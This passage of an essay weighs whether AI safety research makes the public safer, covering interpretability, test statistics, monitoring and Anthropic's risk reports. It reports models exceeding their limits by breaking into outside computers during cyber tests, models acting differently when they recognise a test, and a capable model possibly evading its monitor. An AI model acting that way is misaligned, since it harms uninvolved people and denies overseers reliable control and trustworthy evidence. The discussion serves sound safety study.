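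By that measure the team made steady progress, but it could not say how much that progress mattered. A perfect reconstruction would have been a great achievement, but a slightly smaller error was little guide to what the team could now do. The team learned more from practical tasks. It had expected a detector built from these features to work better on unfamiliar data, but this turned out to be mostly false. The features were also disappointing for making a model forget dangerous knowledge. The team reported that in the Sonnet 4.5 experiment the features did no better than the simpler method of comparing two descriptions.

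Sparse autoencoders were more useful when researchers did not know what they were looking for. They helped show that models represent which people and things they can recall facts about, and helped investigators uncover a hidden goal. The team therefore lowered their priority but did not call them useless. It thinks it could not have made this decision with any confidence by measuring only reconstruction error.

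### The case for complete understanding

Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, defended the older ambition of complete understanding in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, also from December 2025. He compares practical methods to debugging a program by printing a few values at a time. Each printout gives a small and possibly misleading clue, whereas a debugging tool can show at once that several of your assumptions were wrong. Complete understanding would help most when two explanations predict the same behaviour, as when a well-behaved model might be honest or might be waiting for a chance to misbehave.

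Gao also argues that someone who knows why a safety method works has a better chance of telling when it will stop working, which matters because he expects human-level AI to be very different from today's models. Nanda's team thinks the first dangerous systems will probably be fairly similar to current ones, at least if they arrive soon. Much of the dispute depends on this disagreement, which no task on today's models can settle.

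Gao agrees that researchers need feedback, but he thinks ambitious interpretability already has good measures. One tests circuits, the small groups of model parts that produce a particular behaviour. Researchers replace everything outside the circuit with average values and check whether the model can still do the task. If it can, the circuit probably contains the parts the task depends on. A well-known circuit from 2022 used over 1,500 channels, spread across more than two dozen components with 64 channels each. Gao's team has since explained behaviour of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons.

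That is a large improvement, but the comparison is not quite fair. Gao's team trained new models to have simple circuits, while the 2022 researchers explained a model that already existed. Gao expects people can extend the method to existing models. He also says that every current method scores zero on the strictest tests anyone has thought of, so the field has to use weaker ones for now.

One critic replied that complete understanding is impossible because AI models contain too much detail for any person to grasp. The critic added that if Gao settled for more reliable but incomplete answers, there would be little reason to call the work ambitious. A supporter answered that practical methods are also limited, because developers who keep using a warning sign to correct a model may teach it to hide the sign. If they understood the cause of the problem, they could correct that instead.

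As of 2026, researchers have not settled how useful sparse autoencoders are. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) still describes them as a valuable tool, and Anthropic researchers are developing new versions. In AuditBench, they helped agents discover that one model was biased against AI regulation. The agents succeeded in 8 of 16 audits with sparse autoencoders and 1 without. But the agents succeeded in 15 of 16 with either text completion or prefilling with a helper, neither of which involves looking inside the model. This fits Nanda's advice to begin with simple methods.

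Gao's argument is strongest for models whose behaviour reveals little. The closest examples in AuditBench are the models that learned from conversations and then had the stronger training in secrecy. Agents that could look inside those models did slightly worse on average than agents that could only ask them questions. Either the tools are still too crude or the agents cannot yet use them well. If deeper understanding leads to better tools, these models would be a good test of those tools.

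## Whether AI safety research makes the public safer

A tool that finds planted faults in test models helps the public only if somebody uses it on real models and fewer people are harmed as a result. For a harm like fraud, researchers can check this by counting victims before and after the tool is used. They can't do the same for the disasters that worry AI safety researchers most, because there is no way to count disasters that didn't happen.

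Like any precaution, safety research is worth the reduction in the probability of a disaster multiplied by the loss the disaster would cause. If research lowers the chance of a disaster that would kill a million people from 2 percent to 1 percent, it saves 10,000 lives on average. But people will almost certainly see the same outcome, no disaster, with or without the research.

### What a quiet record shows

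Years without a disaster are evidence that safety research is working, but only if such years would be less likely without it. Suppose a disaster has a 1 percent chance of happening each year if the research works and a 5 percent chance if it doesn't. Someone who starts out 50 percent confident that the research works should be 51 percent confident after one year without a disaster and 60 percent confident after ten. So even if the research had cut the risk by four fifths, a decade without a disaster would be only weak evidence that it worked.

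The record for modern AI is much shorter. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, about four years ago. If the risk of a catastrophe had been the same in each of those years, four years without one would rule out, with 95 percent confidence, only a risk above 53 percent a year. The risk has probably changed, because models have become far more capable. The record also could never include human extinction, because nobody would be left to look back at it.

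Smaller incidents happen more often, so they are more informative, but a record can also show few incidents because nobody has searched it properly. On July 30, 2026, Anthropic reported three cases in which its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' computers during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the company had scanned about 141,000 transcripts but left out some it should have included. Anthropic found a fourth case, from January, only in August, while gathering transcripts for METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models. It then scanned 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. The second scan is much better evidence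 than the first, but Claude itself reviewed the 9.2 million transcripts that looked suspicious and may have missed the same things in all of them.

Safeguards can fail unnoticed too. According to a cybersecurity blogger's guide, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in its classifiers, the programs that screen for dangerous material, and raised one of its risk ratings for chemical and biological weapons as a result. The gap was part of the reason there were no alarms during those months.

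### The rule of three

Developers can run far more tests than history has provided years, and a simple formula gives the most that a run of clean tests can show. Suppose a model fails with probability *p* each time, and the tests are independent. The chance of seeing no failures in *n* tests is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, set this chance to 5 percent:

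(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

A surgeon who has done 30 operations without a death can only say that the death rate is probably below about 10 percent. This estimate comes from what statisticians call the rule of three, which James Hanley and Abby Lippman-Hand explained to doctors in the 1983 article *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?*

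| Tests with no failures | Highest plausible failure rate | Failures at that rate in a billion uses |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 10 million |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 million |
| 3 million | 1 in a million | 1,000 |
| 3 billion | 1 in a billion | 1 |

To show that a model fails less than once in a million uses, a developer needs about three million tests without a failure. That is feasible if each test is one short question and a program can mark the answer. It is much harder if each test is a week of work by an AI agent. Even then, a model that people use a billion times could fail a thousand times, which might be tolerable for rude answers but not for help with a biological weapon.

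Three million tests are rarely all independent, because developers often write a few hundred scenarios and have a program vary the names and wording. If a model always treats the versions of a scenario alike, three million prompts based on 300 scenarios amount to only 300 tests. The upper limit is then 1 percent, 10,000 times higher than it would be for three million independent tests.

The tests must also resemble the situations in which people will use the model. A developer can't sample next year's uses, and criminals will look for requests that nobody tested. A model may behave better when it recognises a test, as Claude Sonnet 4.5 seems to have done. More tests of the same kind would not solve these problems, because the rule of three only gives an upper bound on the failure rate in conditions like those of the tests.

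Safety tests are sometimes unrepresentative because they are harsher than normal use. In 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, gave Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise on a simulated network, with internet access on and the usual safeguards against hacking off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of the 43 runs the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations. This 21 percent rate should not be applied to ordinary conversations with a public model. But the people affected were outsiders who had not agreed to take part, so the safety test itself did some harm.

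### How engineers reach one in a billion

*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) notes that commercial aviation regulators treat one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours as a design target. By the rule of three, a manufacturer would need three billion hours without a failure to confirm that by testing alone, which would take too long. Engineers meet the target partly by combining parts that back each other up. Suppose a plane has two control systems and can fly with either. If each has run for 100,000 hours without failing, its failure rate is probably below 3 in 100,000 per hour. If the two fail independently, the chance that both fail in the same hour is below 0.00003 × 0.00003, or about one in a billion.

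AI developers use a similar argument when they have one model watch another. Its weak point is the assumption that the two systems fail independently. If one failure in every hundred has a cause that disables both, the limit on their joint failure rate rises to about 3 in 10 million, over 300 times higher than if their failures were independent. Two AI models that learned from much of the same text may well share blind spots, and a capable model, unlike an engine part, might deliberately avoid what its monitor looks for.

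Navaie uses the aviation figure only as an analogy. AI researchers have no long record of accidents and no complete list of ways a model can fail, and the systems they study soon change. Navaie also accepts that no finite set of tests can guarantee that a general-purpose system is safe, because people can use it in unlimited ways.

### Navaie's standards of evidence

In July 2026 Navaie, a researcher at Lancaster University, proposed a code for how AI safety researchers should support their claims. Most AI researchers try to show that a system can do something, and they report its average performance. Safety researchers have to show that a system will not do something even when people try to make it, and they focus mainly on the worst case. A score of 99.9 percent would please most AI researchers, but Navaie thinks a safety researcher learns more from the 0.1 percent of cases that failed.

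The code has eight principles. Researchers would register their hypotheses in advance, share their code and data unless that would be dangerous, and publish failures as well as successes. They would keep a running list of what they don't know and label speculation as speculation. The most demanding principle requires anyone who makes a major safety claim to commission at least one independent team to try to refute it. Navaie intends the code to let outsiders check the evidence, not to certify any system as safe.

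Navaie checked ten alignment papers and found that none cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to break its central claim. Nine discussed their limitations substantively. Only the four papers on topics where the purpose is to attack the system reported how their methods performed in the worst case or under attack.

Because the sample has only ten papers, the 95 percent intervals are wide. They run from 0 to 27.8 percent for independent verification and from 59.6 to 98.2 percent for limitations. Navaie was also the only person who classified the papers, so nobody knows whether a second reader would have agreed. Navaie calls the results indicative and is preparing a study of at least 30 papers with two readers, but argues that even 27.8 percent would show that independent verification is uncommon.

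That conclusion is probably right, but the measure puts new papers at a disadvantage. Other teams usually try to replicate a result after its publication, so the original paper cannot cite them. A better measure would track what happened to each claim over the next two or three years. Nine papers discussed their limitations, but this is less reassuring than it sounds. In a separate check of eight papers, Navaie found that hardly any had tried to quantify the remaining risk.

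The code would be hard to apply to every major claim. An independent attack takes time and skilled people, and in a field where models change every few months, the results may arrive too late to be useful. Navaie would therefore apply stricter requirements to some claims than to others. This seems sensible, since a company that relies on a claim to release a powerful model has much more to justify than a student who publishes an early idea.

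### Why METR thought the risk was low

Anthropic publishes reports on how likely its own models are to cause a catastrophe, and METR has reviewed several of them. In the first, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Bowman, Wagner and colleagues rated the risk from models acting against their developers' intentions as very low but not negligible. METR (2026) reached the same conclusion about Claude Opus 4.6, but said it would have been less confident if the public had not already used the model for weeks without a major incident. That record was good evidence that the model didn't cause obvious trouble every day, but much weaker evidence about rare failures or about a model that would misbehave only if it had a real chance of success.

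In August 2026 Anthropic raised its risk rating from "very low" to "low". METR responded in October with Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes's (2026) *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right about the risk, mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. Some examples that Anthropic left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

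The probability of a catastrophe is roughly the chance that a model attempts something catastrophic, times the chance that it can do it, times the chance that nobody stops it. Two models can therefore be equally safe today for different reasons, and the difference matters because AI models keep improving.

| | Attempts it | Is able to | Nobody stops it | Risk today | Risk if the next version is able to half the time |
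|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Badly aligned, weak model | 20% | 0.1% | 50% | 0.01% | 5% |
| Well aligned, stronger model | 0.1% | 20% | 50% | 0.01% | 0.025% |

The public is equally safe with either model this year, but only the second model is safe because of alignment research. When the models' abilities improve, the risk from the first rises by a factor of 500 and the risk from the second by a factor of two and a half. If METR is right, the safety of Anthropic's models in July 2026 depended partly on their limited abilities, as the first model's does. Safety researchers can still take some credit, since they developed many of the tests that measure those abilities. Knowing that a model is weak helps a company decide whether to release it, but doesn't make the next one safer.

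METR's reviews of another danger, a catastrophe from AI taking over research and development, suggest how long AI models' abilities will stay limited. In May 2026, METR said Anthropic had not adequately supported its view that this risk was very low. In November, METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the risk from the models of July 15 had been low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

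Jurkovic and colleagues describe the October review as relatively lightweight. They based it only on Anthropic's internal report, so they may have been too hard on safeguards that the report described badly, or too easy on problems it left out. For the November review, METR had much more of Anthropic's private data. Anthropic could also have vetoed the October review or cut any part of it, though it cut nothing and the reviewers did not change their conclusions.

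### Anthropic's case

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) relies partly on the company's models being weak, but its central claim is that they are unlikely to be good at misbehaving in secret. If that is true, Anthropic would probably have noticed serious misalignment, and its tests have found none on a catastrophic scale. The report adds that a model would probably need several attempts to do great harm, and that monitoring would catch at least one. This is a reasonable way to treat a lack of evidence for misalignment as evidence against it, but the whole argument depends on the models being bad at secrecy. Anthropic acknowledges this, and lists among the report's limitations that models may be better at hiding things, or at recognising tests, than it believes.

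Anthropic has also begun to let outsiders check its claims. In October 2026 it gave a METR team access much like an employee's. The company's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says Anthropic can't publish all its evidence, because some would help criminals and some is commercially sensitive. It also says evaluators should not own shares in a company they assess. This outside review comes closer to the independent checking that Navaie found missing from the ten papers.

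Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made a more direct case that its safety work protects the public. He was replying to Nathan Calvin, a critic who had listed ways the company was speeding up AI or weakening its commitments. In the reply, quoted in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, Amodei says Anthropic has blocked potential attempts to use its models for biological weapons. He also says it had its powerful Mythos models in February 2026 but gave them only to a limited set of partners until their general release in June. He says many companies were able to strengthen their defences in that time, before hackers could get anything similar.

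These cases are better evidence of public benefit than a record with no incidents, because they describe specific dangers and what someone did about them. They still need to be compared with what would have happened anyway. Nobody knows how many of the people Anthropic blocked could have made a weapon with its help, or whether they found help elsewhere. Delaying Mythos's release protected the public more than releasing it in February would have, but perhaps not more than never building it.

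Amodei answers that last point with his "race to the top". He believes a frontier company can raise standards across the industry by showing that responsible development is possible, but has much less influence if it falls behind. Calvin's list included deals for $500 billion of computing power and heavy spending on using AI to speed up AI research. If safety research makes each model half as dangerous but leads companies to build and release three times as many, the total risk rises by half. If competitors would have built equally dangerous models anyway, the safer company reduces the risk, but neither side can observe what the industry would have done without Anthropic.

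Safety research can also succeed without protecting anyone if companies don't use it. In 2026, OpenAI's agents hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during an evaluation. MINT Research's *Agent Risks and Oversight* (2026) reports that monitors which read the agents' written reasoning would have alerted security staff more than a day before the break-in, but they were not running. The monitors were a success as research, but by the standard of public usefulness they achieved nothing that day.

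### Whose safety counts

A claim that AI is becoming safer for "the public" can refer to very different people. Current users want a chatbot that doesn't give them bad medical advice. AI also harms others who never chose to use it, such as scam victims or the organisations that Mythos 5 affected. A global catastrophe could harm everyone alive and people not yet born.

Members of the public can have conflicting interests in AI safety. Amodei admits that Anthropic's filters against biological weapons also block a good deal of legitimate biology, and that this has been painful for the company. The filters protect everyone from a rare disaster, but they hinder scientists, and patients may wait longer for a treatment as a result.

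Suppose a funder must choose between a project that will certainly prevent 500 deaths from bad medical advice and one that lowers the chance of human extinction by one in ten million. With about 8.2 billion people alive, the second project saves 820 lives on average. If the funder also counts 100 billion people who might live in later centuries, the average rises to more than 10,000. A funder who counts only the users of one company's chatbot would choose the first project.

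Many philosophers think future people matter as much as present ones. Others think that preventing someone from existing does not wrong them, so extinction would be bad mainly for those who die in it. This disagreement affects the choice less than the estimate of one in ten million does. If the true figure is one in a hundred million, the second project saves only 82 living people on average, and no test could distinguish the two figures. Even someone who counts only people alive today has a strong reason to prevent extinction if the risk is near the 5 percent that the median AI researcher gave and research can noticeably reduce it.

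Progress in reducing present harms is easier to check, which may draw money toward that work even when another problem is more important. Funders could also give too much to work on distant catastrophes, because researchers can claim enormous benefits without having to show that anyone has received them.

### What people fear and want

Americans are worried about AI, and most think it is developing too fast. In AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026), 64 percent of US adults held that view and only 8 percent thought development was too slow. Our World in Data compared five surveys in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI* (2026) and found more negative than positive answers in each. In a Quinnipiac poll from September 2026, 73 percent were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival.

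Ipsos surveyed 32 countries for *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* and found that people in Asia and Latin America were more excited about AI, while people in Europe and North America were more nervous. A research agenda based on American polls would therefore reflect the fears of a small part of the public that AI affects.

The polls also reveal little about priorities, because a person can be very concerned about several things at once. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi (2025) ran three survey experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Reading about extinction made people more worried about catastrophic risks but no less worried about immediate harms, which still concerned them more. Someone who told Quinnipiac they were afraid for human survival might still want researchers to work on fraud first.

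There is a good case for taking public opinion into account. People who never agreed to the risk have to live with it, while many experts earn their living from AI or from warning about it. Computer scientists also have no special authority on how to weigh a small chance of extinction against a certain harm today, because that is a question of values.

One argument against relying on public opinion is that most people have had little reason to think about which research would help. In the 2022 forecasting tournament, members of the public predicted events much less accurately than specialists did. Poll answers can also change with the wording of a question or after a month of alarming news, whereas a research project may take years. Polls cannot include people who are not yet born. A field that followed public opinion closely might neglect a problem few voters have heard of, such as models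 recognising when they are being tested, even though several of the dangers voters fear depend on it.

The two sides are partly arguing about different decisions. The public has the better claim to decide how much risk is acceptable and whose harm should count most, while researchers are better placed to decide which methods could reduce that risk. Ordinary polls are a poor way to learn even what the public thinks about risk and harm, because they rarely mention what people would have to give up for a precaution. In Kitcher's well-ordered science, people would hear the evidence and each other's needs before choosing, and a citizens' panel could attempt a modest version of that. It could ask, for example, whether people would accept slower medical research in return for a lower risk of an engineered pandemic. But if most people simply want AI to develop more slowly, choosing different research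 projects won't achieve that, and they will have to ask their governments for it.
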